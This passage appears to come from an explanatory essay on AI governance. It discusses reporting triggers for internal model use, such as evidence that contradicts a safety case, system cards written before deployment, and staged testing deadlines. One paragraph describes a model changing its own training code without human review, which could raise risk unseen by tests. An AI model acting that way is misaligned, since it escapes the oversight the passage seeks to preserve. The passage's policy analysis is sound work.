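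They mention one promising definition, which is a change that invalidates the company's published safety case, its argument for why its use of a model is safe. Suppose the argument assumes that models cannot work unsupervised for more than a day. Any evidence that a model can do so would trigger a report, whether it came from a broad benchmark, a threat-specific test or the experience of staff. Companies would have to write arguments specific enough for evidence to contradict, because a vague argument is compatible with almost any evidence.

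Stix and colleagues would require companies to write a system card before internal use begins and share it with selected staff and government agencies. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview shows that a company can delay internal use for a short check. A day is enough for automated benchmarks but not for a trial with human volunteers. A staged rule could therefore require the quick tests and a notice to the regulator before staff start using a model widely, and set a later deadline for the slower tests.

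Even this rule would miss some increases in risk. A company could let an existing model change its training code without human review, which might greatly increase the danger without changing any test score. Charnock and colleagues therefore list, among their four most important disclosures, the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. A large drop in that proportion should trigger a report by itself.

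A far more radical plan would make most triggers unnecessary. Leading AI projects would publish their code, experiments and training runs as they happened, and keep secret only the model weights, some of the training data and a little other sensitive information. Outside experts could then spot a new capability without waiting for a company to report it. Rivals and secret projects would also get the methods, so the plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China to limit the speed of AI development. In a more cautious version, government inspectors would work inside the data centres and release redacted reports. Governments would still need to decide which findings the inspectors must publish and how soon.
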